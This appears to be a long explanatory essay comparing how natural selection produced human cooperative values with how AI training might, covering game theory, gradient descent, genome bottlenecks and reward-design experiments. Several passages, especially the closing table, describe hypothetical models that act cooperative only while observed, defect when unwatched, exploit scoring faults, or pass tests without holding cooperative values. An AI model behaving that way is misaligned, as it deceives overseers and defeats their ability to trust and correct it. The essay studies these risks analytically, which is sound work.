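# How AI development differs from biological evolution in forming cooperative values

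## How could evolution turn useful cooperation into something people value for itself?

Humans cooperate with strangers and other non-relatives to a degree unusual among animals. Many also value fairness, honesty and other people's welfare for their own sake, even when doing so is against their interests. Biologists attribute much of this to natural selection, in which some heritable variants become more common because they leave more descendants than others. Companies now build AI systems that plan and act, and some writers expect similar pressures to give these systems similar values. They think systems that are trained among other agents, or that compete with each other, may come to want to cooperate. Others respond that human ancestors evolved under particular conditions, several of which AI development may lack.

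To compare AI development with evolution, we first need to know how evolution shaped human cooperation. Why cooperative people left more descendants is a different question from what those people wanted, though the two are often confused.

### Reasons and motives

A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because cheating would lose her customers is cooperating instrumentally. Honesty serves her other goals, and she would drop it if it stopped doing so. Her neighbour gives correct change because he does not want to cheat anyone, so honest dealing has intrinsic value for him. On an ordinary day they behave the same way. But if a customer who could not count came in the day before each sold the shop, she could cheat without losing business, while he would still give correct change.

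The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* uses practical reasoning to distinguish wanting something as a means from wanting it for its own sake. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. This new desire is instrumental because it depends on the desire for espresso and the belief about where to find it. Such a chain must start with desires that this kind of reasoning did not produce, and people want the objects of those desires for their own sake. These starting desires need not involve affection, since one can be a desire to do one's duty, which is neither selfish nor a desire for anyone's well-being. So an agent could value keeping its agreements for their own sake and feel nothing for the other party.

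The evolutionary reason for a trait is separate from either sort of desire, and parental love is the standard example. Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's own fitness (roughly, how many descendants it will have) and raises another's, regardless of what the actor thinks or wants. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, whose 1998 work the encyclopedia follows here, pointed out that parents who want their children to flourish are psychological altruists but usually not biological ones, because helping a child raises the parent's own fitness. Selection favoured parental love because it spread genes, but parents can want their children to be well without knowing anything about genes.

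### How selection can favour helping

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* uses vervet monkeys to show why helping puzzled Darwinians. Suppose some monkeys in a group call out when they see a predator and others keep quiet. The quiet ones benefit from the warnings without drawing attention to themselves, so they should leave more offspring, and callers should eventually disappear.

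William Hamilton's solution in the 1960s was kin selection. A gene can spread by making its bearer help relatives who are likely to carry copies of it. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Selection therefore favours giving up one expected offspring so that a sibling has three more (1.5 > 1), but not so that a first cousin does (0.375 < 1). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism*, William FitzPatrick applies this reasoning to sterile worker bees, whose genetics make sisters more closely related to one another than they would be to their own offspring. He adds that the theory has come under renewed scrutiny in recent years.

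Kinship cannot explain help between unrelated people. In 1971, Robert Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism as an explanation, in which one person helps another now and receives help later. The difficulty is the temptation to accept help without returning it, which game theorists model as the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell in the payoff table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

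| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes the calculation. Let δ, the discount factor, be the worth of a point in the next round relative to a point now; it can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets 5, then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

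3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the cooperator expects 30 points and the defector 14. At δ = 0.2, the cooperator expects 3.75 and the defector 5.25, so cooperation breaks down.

The threshold of 0.5 applies when players respond as harshly as possible, ending cooperation for good after one defection. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is milder, so players must be more patient for cooperation to last. A player facing tit-for-tat can alternate between defecting and cooperating to collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and steady cooperation matches that only once δ reaches 2/3. Even a high δ doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if both players always defect, neither has a reason to change.

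People also choose whom to deal with by watching how others behave toward third parties. A defector who takes 5 from one neighbour may then lose the 3s he would have had from everyone else. *Social interdependencies* (van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart, 2026) describes a similar process in stable animal groups, where individuals keep track of what their partners and other group members do, and switch partners when a bond stops benefiting them. Over time, partners come to depend on each other's help, so each benefits from the other's survival and would harm itself by exploiting the other.

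Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used ethnographic records of 60 societies to examine how much of human morality these routes explain. They looked for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping kin, returning favours and dividing disputed resources, and checked whether people judged each one good or bad. The judgements were uniformly positive, and most of the seven appeared in most of the societies. This is good evidence that people nearly everywhere praise cooperation, but it doesn't show whether they want it for its own sake, because even a calculating person has reason to praise honesty in others.

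### Why caring, when calculation might do?

In the repeated game, two perfectly selfish players can cooperate indefinitely without caring about each other if δ is above 0.5. The game explains why cooperation benefits them but leaves their motives open. Reciprocal altruism therefore doesn't have to involve selfish calculation, though writers have sometimes read it that way. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* points out that Trivers himself suggested moralistic aggression, an angry response to cheats, as a motive that could drive reciprocity. This raises the question of why selection might have favoured feelings over calculation.

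Evolution may have favoured concern for others partly because calculating the return on each favour is difficult. An animal would have to estimate how likely it is to meet a partner again, who is watching, and what it will get back. FitzPatrick suggests that a fairly undiscriminating sense of concern could have been a less demanding mechanism, provided that human ancestors rarely had the chance to waste it on outsiders. This would also explain behaviour that makes no strategic sense, such as sending money to starving children abroad who can never repay it. On this view, the donor's concern resembles a taste for fatty food, a disposition that was once useful and persists where it no longer is. FitzPatrick calls the field largely speculative. Another possibility is that the donor simply reflected on morality and reached a conclusion.

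Caring about a partner also makes an agent less likely to give in to temptation. In the game above, defecting brings 2 extra points immediately, while the later losses have to be predicted. An agent that discounts the future too steeply, or wrongly thinks it is unobserved, will take the 2 points. Now suppose a player values each point her partner gets as much as w points of her own. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates if w is greater than 2/3, even in a single round. Sober and Wilson made a related argument about parents. A parent who wants the child to be safe needs only to notice danger, but one who wants only his own peace of mind must also believe that helping will bring it, and that belief can fail. Their critics reply that a strong enough link between the child's distress and the parent's own would be just as dependable.

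Sincere feeling is also harder to fake. This makes moral emotions useful as commitment devices, which bind a person to later acts she might otherwise be tempted to avoid.

Van Schaik and colleagues argue that parental care evolved first. A bird that leaves the nest to forage must bring back food it has not eaten, with no chick in sight to prompt it, and this requires an intrinsic motivation to care. Evolution later reused the same hormonal mechanisms, including oxytocin, for bonds between mates and friends. As evidence, they cite a review of reciprocity in primates, in which about 73 per cent of studies involving grooming found that animals returned help they had received, compared with 38 per cent of studies involving token exchange. This would suggest that primates reciprocate more readily through bonding than by keeping track of favours. However, the sample is small and the difference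 is not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

Caring can leave people open to exploitation. The player whose w is 2/3 cooperates even with someone who is certain to defect, and real people do something similar. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* describes experiments by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which people who felt empathy for a partner cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma even after the partner had defected. We would therefore expect evolved caring to be selective, and it is. *Creating a Compassionate World* notes that it can be very hard to get a ewe to accept an orphaned lamb. Human concern extends further, but it still comes with suspicion, resentment and favouritism.

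### The optimistic argument about AI

Whether AI systems will also come to value cooperation for itself depends on how developers make them. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. In gradient descent, software measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats. A language model is first pretrained to predict text that is mostly human writing. It then usually goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Evolution could not adjust brains as directly as gradient descent adjusts weights, and had to shape them through the limited information in a genome.

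In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, set out the optimists' argument in order to reject it. The argument starts from the premise that any superintelligence will be produced by some training process. If that process puts a young mind among other agents with their own desires, rewards it for getting along with them and penalises it for crossing them, one of the common ways for the mind to develop may be to adopt kindness as a core goal. The evidence offered is that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, because people are fairly good at detecting those who only pretend to care, and the pretenders do worse. The resulting AI might not share human taste in jokes or paintings, but it could still want to work with people. Soares calls this an amalgam of what he tentatively takes several others to believe, so they might put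 it differently.

One of them, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, makes a much stronger claim. The essay, by a self-taught writer who worked on it with an AI model, treats cooperation as the state that complex adaptive systems tend toward and compares defection to cancer, in which a cell stops serving the body and multiplies for itself. It names findings that would count against its claim, such as experiments in which more intelligent artificial systems defect more. But the cancer comparison tells us little about agents with different origins and goals, because the cells of one body are near-copies of one another, with r close to 1, and Hamilton's rule already predicts that they will cooperate. The essay also argues that a superintelligence would foresee the damage defection does and have strong instrumental reasons to avoid it. Cooperation of that kind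 would last only as long as those reasons did.

The more modest claim, that reward can create an intrinsic desire, is better supported. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Piccinini and Schulz (2019) hold that reward-based learning, a process so old that sea slugs have it, can give an organism new desires as well as new behaviour, including an ultimate desire for someone else's welfare. If so, a selfish learning mechanism can produce an unselfish result. Whether reinforcement learning works this way in a neural network is an open question, and evidence from humans cannot settle it.

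Soares's main reply is that an agent can get the benefits of kindness by other means. He grants that kind ancestors had more children, presumably because others trusted them and allied with them more easily. Partly adopting another's goals is one way to get those benefits, but an agent could instead build a record of honest dealing, make its reasoning legible to its partners, or merge with a potential ally. He adds that even agents that do adopt each other's goals must settle how far to do so, how long to be patient and which kinds of cheating to notice, and a mind unlike a human one would probably settle these differently. It might also examine its own kindness, conclude that game theory would serve it better, and remove the kindness. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, a page on the website of Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone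 Dies*, offers the analogy of submarines, which move through water perfectly well without quite swimming.

This seriously weakens the claim that cooperation must lead to caring, since it shows that an agent can be a reliable partner without caring. It does not show that caring is improbable. For humans, the substitutes were mostly unavailable or difficult, because nobody could open their mind for inspection or merge with a neighbour, and a good record took years to build. Caring was probably the easiest option. Which option is easiest for an AI system depends on how it is developed.

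### Three processes that people call AI evolution

"AI evolution" can mean at least three things, and an argument about one often fails for the others.

When the optimists talk about rewarding a mind for cooperating, they usually mean training a single model. This training changes one set of weights step by step and doesn't require a population or offspring.

Selection among models is a different process, in which developers keep some versions and discard others, buyers choose between products, and companies imitate what sells. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and variants spread at different rates. A market in AI models arguably meets all three. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), expects this process to favour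 selfish systems because competition will wear down the safety measures that might have prevented it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, compare the process to animal domestication, in which intelligent breeders can select for docility.

In the third process, systems copy themselves and no human decides which copies survive. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call this an ecosystem scenario and contrast it with breeder scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction. Boudry accepts that an ecosystem scenario would be dangerous, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he disputes how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to AI systems that have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt, but concede that this is not yet a result of evolution.

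Lewontin's conditions are enough for some kind of selection, but not for kindness, since they also hold for viruses. For people to become kind, evolution had to supply further conditions, which the table lists.

| Condition | Its part in human evolution | Possible difference in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blind variation over many generations | Selection could keep only what chance produced | Gradient descent computes each change |
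| Inheritance through a small genome | Genes passed on general dispositions, not detailed plans | Developers can copy weights exactly |
| Partly hidden minds | People judged one another by conduct and emotion | Minds may be fully readable, or opaque |
| Rough equality of power | A group could restrain any one member | One system may outmatch all others |
| Changing roles | Today's giver might need help tomorrow | A system may know its future position |
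| Lasting rivalry | Allies stayed valuable | A winner may have no rivals left |
| Time to reach equilibrium | Strategies met many challengers | Competition may end within a few rounds |

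## Does gradient descent shape values the way natural selection did?

Natural selection and gradient descent both work through repeated small improvements, without anyone designing the finished mind in advance. This is partly why some people expect training to make AI systems kind, as evolution made many humans kind. But selection changes the genes that build a brain, whereas gradient descent changes the network itself. Much of the disagreement about AI values is about how much this difference matters.

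### One step of each process

When animals reproduce, mutation and the shuffling of the parents' genes make the offspring slightly different from one another. Biologists call this variation blind because it arises whether or not it is useful. Some offspring then leave more descendants than others. Selection acts on whole animals, so a foal with a helpful new gene for running and a harmful one for digestion may die before passing on either.

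Gradient descent changes a single network without producing offspring. After each batch of examples, it moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the network's error, or loss. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, that meant about 405 billion adjustments per batch.

The standard equation for change under selection comes from the biologist Russell Lande. The simplest form of gradient descent resembles it.

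| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| **Equation** | Δz̄ = Gβ | Δθ = −η∇L |
| **What changes** | z̄, the average traits of a population | θ, the weights of one network |
| **What gives the direction** | β, the slope of fitness with respect to each trait | ∇L, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight |
| **What scales the step** | G, the heritable variation in the traits | η, a learning rate that developers choose |

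*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) explains that β points up the steepest slope of fitness. Gradient descent goes down the steepest slope of the loss, which is the same idea with the sign reversed. The bigger difference is G, a grid of numbers for how much heritable variation each trait has and which traits tend to vary together. G can turn evolution away from the steepest route.

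Suppose selection favours boldness with a slope of 0.3 and disfavours aggression with a slope of −0.1. Each trait has a genetic variance of 1, and because some genes raise both, their covariance is 0.5. Boldness changes by 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.25, and aggression by 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × (−0.1) = 0.05. Aggression rises even though selection disfavours it, whereas plain gradient descent on the same slopes would lower it.

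*Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* (Mallard, Afonso and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which three populations of nematode worms lived in increasingly salty conditions for 50 generations. The researchers measured body size and how often the worms switched between moving forward, moving backward and staying still. Selection theory predicted the overall direction of change, but individual traits did not always move the way selection pushed them. About three quarters of the worms' genetic variation lay along one combination of traits, which only partly matched the direction that selection favoured.

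*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) fits both equations and many other learning algorithms into one formula, in which a matrix rescales a push toward better performance. Evolution supplies this matrix in nature, while programmers choose it for their algorithms. Frank presents the formula as mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it leaves open whether the two processes produce similar minds.

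### Does it matter that mutations are blind?

Gradient descent calculates a useful change, which looks like a great advantage over waiting for a lucky mutation. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) worked out how the two methods compare on the same network.

Their version of evolution starts with one network and adds a small random number, of typical size σ, to each weight. This mutation stays if it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. If it raises the loss by ΔL, it stays with probability e^(−κΔL), where κ sets how strict the selection is. Otherwise the weights return to their previous values. The procedure then repeats.

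A network with a single weight shows why this resembles gradient descent. Suppose the loss rises with slope s as the weight increases. Upward and downward mutations are equally likely, and all the downward ones survive. An upward mutation of size ε survives with a probability of about 1 − κsε, so on average it moves the weight κsε² less than if it always survived. Half of all mutations are upward and the average of ε² is σ², so the weight drifts downward by κσ²s/2 per step on average. Gradient descent with a learning rate of κσ²/2 would move it by the same amount.

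Whitelam and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of weights. As mutations become very small, mutation and selection amount to gradient descent plus random noise, and averaging over many separate runs removes the noise. If the network accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss, the average step still points downhill but has a fixed length of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 evolutionary runs closely followed gradient descent. They then repeated the test on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, and the averaged network was again almost the same as the one gradient descent produced.

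Blind variation is still very slow. A random mutation to N weights has a typical length of σ√N, which is about 87σ for the network with 7,489 parameters, but the average progress downhill is only 0.4σ. For a network with 405 billion weights, that progress would be about one part in 1.6 million of the mutation's length. But in the cases the proof covers, blind variation takes longer and, on average, leads the weights to the same place as gradient descent. This makes it harder to argue that blind variation itself made people kind.

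The proof doesn't cover all of human evolution, however. It is exact only for vanishingly small mutations to a single network, and Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as populations of communicating networks or networks whose wiring changes, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. It also assumes that a given set of weights always has the same loss, whereas the value of a social trait changes with the population. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defectors score lower as defection becomes more common.

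### From genes to values

Genes shape a person's values indirectly, by guiding the growth of a brain that finds some things rewarding from the start, such as warmth and company, and that learns from experience. A child then comes to love particular people, whom the genes could not have specified. In 20 years, selection completes roughly one step of adjusting the genes, while a brain that updates itself twice a second would do so more than a billion times. Most of what a brain learns dies with it, though culture passes some of it on.

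Biologists disagree about how much genes determine in advance. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning, and that animals learn so fast because they are born with highly structured brains. Spiders, for instance, can build webs soon after birth. So selection can sometimes tie a feeling or a skill to something quite specific, even though it acts on the mind only through genes.

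AI development can be compared to biology in two ways. One comparison treats evolution as the training run, since both are long processes of improvement that produce a mind. The other treats the training run as a childhood, and evolution as the developers who write the code, choose the rewards and start again when a model disappoints them. The two comparisons lead to different predictions about what an AI system will want.

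### Why people do not pursue genetic fitness

People who worry about AI often use human evolution as a warning. Natural selection always favoured whatever spread genes, and did so for a very long time, yet people use contraception and care about art. A parent would still love a child who turned out to have no genes. They argue that if such a long and consistent process didn't make humans want to spread their genes, training an AI system to be cooperative may not make it want to cooperate.

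Some AI safety researchers think this precedent tells us very little. Selection could only have made people value genetic fitness if some of them had valued it more than others. But no early human had the concept, so there was no such variation. In Lande's equation, a trait with no heritable variance or covariance does not change, however large the selection gradient β is. Gradient descent doesn't have this limit because it directly changes the network that does the thinking. The idea of honesty also appears throughout a language model's training text, so training can make use of that concept.

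On this view, childhood learning is a better guide than natural selection to how gradient descent shapes values. Someone who grew up happily with dogs will probably not want a world without them, so what people value depends a good deal on what they found rewarding. But this is different from wanting reward itself, since most people would refuse a machine that gave them endless pleasure if switching it on killed a member of their family. An AI system rewarded for cooperating might similarly come to value something close to cooperation.

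People often reply that developers don't write values into a network either. They write the training code and choose the rewards, much as genes set up a brain, and training produces the values. Whatever went wrong between genes and values could therefore go wrong between code and values. The two processes do share this structure, but developers have advantages that selection lacked. They can stop a run, test the model and change the rewards halfway through, whereas selection could only act on how a life turned out. They also use most of their computing power for the run and comparatively little for searching through possible designs, so AI development has no close counterpart to evolution's billion steps of learning for each step of selection.

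I find a different reply harder to answer, and it concerns the phrase "acts directly on cognition".

Gradient descent can change any weight in the network, but the loss depends only on the network's output. On an ordinary day, a training process would give the shopkeeper's calculated honesty the same score as her neighbour's sincere honesty. Direct access to the network makes it possible to build in real honesty, but the score alone isn't enough to tell it from a good substitute. The human case is therefore a weak reason to expect AI systems to ignore what developers train them for, but its weakness is not a reason to expect them to be sincere.

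### How much a genome can hold

Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, each of which is one of four letters. It takes 2 bits to pick one of four, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The useful content is smaller, because much of the sequence is random or repetitive.

The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and a list of their connections might take at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is 100,000 to a million times more than the genome can store (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). The human genome therefore has to rely on general rules for growing a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so its genome could list every connection with room to spare.

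Natural selection also adds information to the genome slowly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, puts the gain among human ancestors at a handful of bits per generation. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove an upper limit that grows with population size. For sexual reproduction with selection on both parents, the limit is 2NC, where N is the number of individuals and C measures how much their fitness varies. With 10,000 individuals and a C of 0.01 bits, the limit is 200 bits per generation. The real gain may be far lower, so "a handful" could be right, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Even at 200 bits per generation, 10,000 generations would add only 250 kilobytes.

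Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight after every batch. The network learns less from each batch than you might expect from the number of weights, because 405 billion adjustments calculated from one batch of text can't carry more information about the world than the batch did. But a batch can contain millions of words, so a network in pretraining still takes in information much faster than a genome does.

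Reinforcement learning provides less information. If the only feedback on a task is pass or fail, the model gets at most one bit per attempt. Information about what developers want may therefore arrive slowly at the stage where they reward cooperation. The storage limit still doesn't apply, because the model can spread what it learns over billions of weights.

### Would a small genome favour real friends?

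Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome's information bottleneck helps explain why people became real friends. Human ancestors did better when others saw them as good friends. The genome had no room for a detailed guide to seeming friendly, including when it was safe to lie, and people needed to look honest before they were clever enough to tell which lies would succeed. Genes that made people actually care about their friends were a simpler solution. A model trained by gradient descent can store vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need for a single disposition that produces them all. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we shouldn't expect gradient descent to produce the same result, even in an exact copy of the ancestral environment.

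We can make this argument more precise with a formula that Shuvaev and colleagues use in their experiments, J = E + γH. Here E is a solution's error, H is its complexity, and γ is the weight given to complexity. The best solution has the lowest J. Suppose that caring about friends has a complexity of 10 and an error of 0.05, because a caring agent sometimes helps without getting anything in return, and that a set of separate rules for seeming friendly has a complexity of 40 and an error of 0.01.

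| Price of complexity (γ) | J for caring | J for separate rules | Better solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.01 + 0.40 = 0.41 | Caring |
| 0.001 | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | Separate rules |

The preference switches at a γ of about 0.0013. In these terms, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that γ was high for evolution and is low for gradient descent. They grant that gradient descent has some bias toward simpler solutions, so its γ is not zero. We can't tell from a network's capacity alone whether it will learn many separate rules or a general one, because a network with room for thousands of separate rules might still learn the general one if that were easier to find.

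The result also depends on caring being the simpler solution, which may have been true only of animals like us. A network has none of the parental-care machinery that evolution could reuse for friendship, so caring might have a complexity of 50 for a network, while "help those who can help you" might have a complexity of 5. Pressure toward simplicity would then produce a calculating agent. Learning from human text might make caring simpler again, if the model already represents kindness in detail. Whether simplicity favours caring or calculation therefore depends on what is simple for the particular system.

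A small genome isn't enough to produce cooperative values. Lions have small genomes too, and as Yudkowsky and Soares note, they routinely kill other lions' cubs. The genome's size also limits only what people inherit. A human brain has ample room to learn when lying is useful, and many people do learn it, yet most of them still care about their friends. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that inheritance explains this, because people learn to lie with brains that already find friendship rewarding.

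Shuvaev and colleagues tested how a bottleneck affects artificial networks. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and used a second network, with about 2,000 parameters, as its genome. The small network had to generate all the weights of the large one. They alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The large network recognised 94 per cent of digits as soon as the small one had generated its weights, compared with about 98 per cent after ordinary training. With a genome 1,038 times smaller than the network, initial accuracy was still 79 per cent.

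The researchers had hoped that compression would also preserve the most general features, so that the network would learn related tasks faster. When they switched from digits to pictures of clothing, the compressed network learned slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights. A deeper network trained on colour photographs did better. Its compressed early layers helped it learn to read house numbers, but its compressed final layers made it do worse than a network starting from random weights. A bottleneck can therefore preserve narrow features, depending on the task and the part of the network. These experiments tested image recognition, so they are only indirect evidence about motives.

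Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, which shows that a genomic bottleneck doesn't require natural selection. If a small genome turned out to encourage sincere cooperation, developers could in principle impose one without evolving anything.

### Evolving a language model

Developers can also replace gradient descent without changing the rest of training. Since 2025, researchers have used evolutionary search to fine-tune language models, or train pretrained models further for some purpose. In a typical version, the software makes many random changes to the weights, scores the resulting models and moves the weights toward the changes that scored best.

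This looks more like natural selection, but the model still starts with what it learned from human text, and the researchers still choose the tasks and the scoring. If the random changes are small, a result that Whitelam and colleagues proved for a simpler procedure gives some reason to expect roughly the same outcome as noisy gradient descent on the same scores. The search also has no equivalent of the small genome, because it changes the weights directly and every copy of the model inherits all of them.

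Yudkowsky and Soares think the most obvious difference between AI systems and human ancestors is the data. Human ancestors had to find mates, and to cooperate and compete in hunter-gatherer groups, whereas AI systems learn to imitate text and solve artificial problems. Evolving the weights instead of using gradient descent would not remove this difference if the text and problems stayed the same.

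## Does rewarding cooperation directly work better than evolving it?

Natural selection favoured cooperative tendencies only where they left human ancestors with more descendants. A developer who wants a cooperative AI system can reward cooperation directly by giving the system a higher score each time it cooperates.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much difference a direct reward makes. Two players who will probably never meet again have no selfish reason to cooperate, because defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If a developer adds 3 points for every cooperative move, cooperating earns 6 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, so even strangers who meet once do better by cooperating.

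Developers can also reward agents for one another's success. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a common version, in which an agent's reward is q times its own score plus 1 − q times the group's average. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5q + 2.5(1 − q) for defecting, so cooperating earns a higher reward when q is below 0.2. At q = 0.2, the partner's points count for two thirds as much as the agent's own, which is the level of concern that made a player cooperate in the earlier example. But the earlier number described what a player wanted, while q describes only what a developer rewards. An agent trained on this reward might come to care about its partner, or it might learn to cooperate for some other reason.

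### Breeding foxes for tameness

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known attempt to select directly for friendliness, breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness alone. Researchers offered each young fox food, tried to stroke it and graded its reaction. They let no more than about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females breed, according to a 1999 account by Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades. They didn't train the foxes and gave them little contact with people, so that differences in tameness would mostly reflect genes.

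Foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters received the top grade. In the tenth generation, 18 per cent of pups received it, and in the twentieth, 35 per cent. The tame foxes also had lower levels of stress hormones than ordinary farm foxes, so selection had changed their physiology as well as their behaviour during the test.

Some of the tame foxes had spotted coats, floppy ears or curly tails, although nobody had selected for these. Many biologists took this as evidence of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that comes with tameness. Kathryn Lord and colleagues disputed this in 2019. They traced the founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century, and found that some of these traits, including spotted coats, already existed there. The change in the foxes' behaviour still stands, but Belyaev started with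 animals whose ancestors had lived in cages around people for generations, so we can't tell from his results how quickly selection could tame a wild fox.

Selection for friendliness therefore worked, and fairly fast. It also seems to have produced foxes that genuinely seek out people, but this may be because no fox could work out that licking a hand would get it chosen for breeding. The breeders could change a fox's reaction to people only by changing things like its fear and its interest in company. A capable language model can know what a test is for, so it could also pass by acting cooperative without having cooperative values.

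### Evolving the rewards that agents learn from

Humans evolved brains that find some things rewarding, and people learn from those rewards. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, imitated this with small neural networks at DeepMind, an AI company. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, but part of the reward came from inside the agent. A tiny second network, whose weights evolved, converted how well each player had recently been doing into extra reward or punishment.

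The agents played two games in groups of five, drawn from a population of 50. In Cleanup, they earned points by picking apples, which grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earned no points. In Harvest, apples grew back more slowly where few were left, so a group that picked as fast as it could soon ran out of apples.

Agents with no internal reward scored a total of about 0 as a group in Cleanup, because too few of them cleaned, and about 400 in Harvest. When partners were random, giving each agent its own evolving reward network did not improve the total in Cleanup and improved it only moderately in Harvest. Wang and colleagues conclude that the networks tended to evolve selfishly.

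Cooperation appeared under two other arrangements. In the first, the researchers grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so cooperators mostly played with each other. In the second, all five players in a game shared one reward network, and the researchers selected networks by the group's total score. The networks that evolved for Cleanup were simple and made other players' success rewarding. Harvest required more complicated networks, perhaps because agents also had to stop one another from taking too many apples.

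Evolving internal rewards worked only once the researchers also made cooperation advantageous, either through the choice of partners or by scoring the whole group. Even then, the shared networks did only about as well as an internal reward that some of the same researchers had earlier designed by hand, which penalised unequal outcomes. In these games, evolution saved people the work of finding the right reward but did not find a better one. The agents also had the unrealistic advantage of seeing exactly how well everyone else was doing.

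### Moral rewards for language models

A language model already has concepts such as betrayal and fairness from its training text, so developers can try rewarding moral behaviour directly instead of evolving it. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) did this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, replacing the game's points with rewards based on two moral theories.

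The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation gives 6, one defection gives 5 and two defections give 2, so cooperating always increases the reward. The deontological reward, named after theories of duty, penalises the model for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, but not for defecting against a defector, so a model that satisfies this rule may be trustworthy without being generous.

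Tennant and colleagues also trained models to play selfishly, then switched to a moral reward, which led the models to unlearn the selfish strategy. Some of what the models learned carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how much this proves, because the test games closely resembled the training game. It also criticises rewarding only the final choice and proposes training on the reasoning behind it as well, which gives a grader more to check. But written reasoning is also output, so a model could learn to write the reasoning that graders like.

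### Three motives with the same score

Suppose a developer trains three models to play the prisoner's dilemma, giving each 1 point for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The first model cares how well its partner does. The second wants a high score. The third has an unrelated goal and cooperates when people are watching, because it expects them to retrain it if they catch it defecting.

During training, people watch all 1,000 rounds. Each model cooperates every time and earns 1,000 points. Reinforcement learning generally strengthens behaviour that scored better than the model's other attempts. Once every attempt earns the maximum score, the score no longer pushes any of the three models toward a different motive.

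Now suppose the developer stops training and puts the models in some new situations.

| Situation | Cares about the partner | Wants a high score | Cooperates while observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People watch and the score favours cooperating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| People watch, but a fault makes the score favour defecting | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Nobody watches, but the score still favours cooperating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects if this helps its goal |
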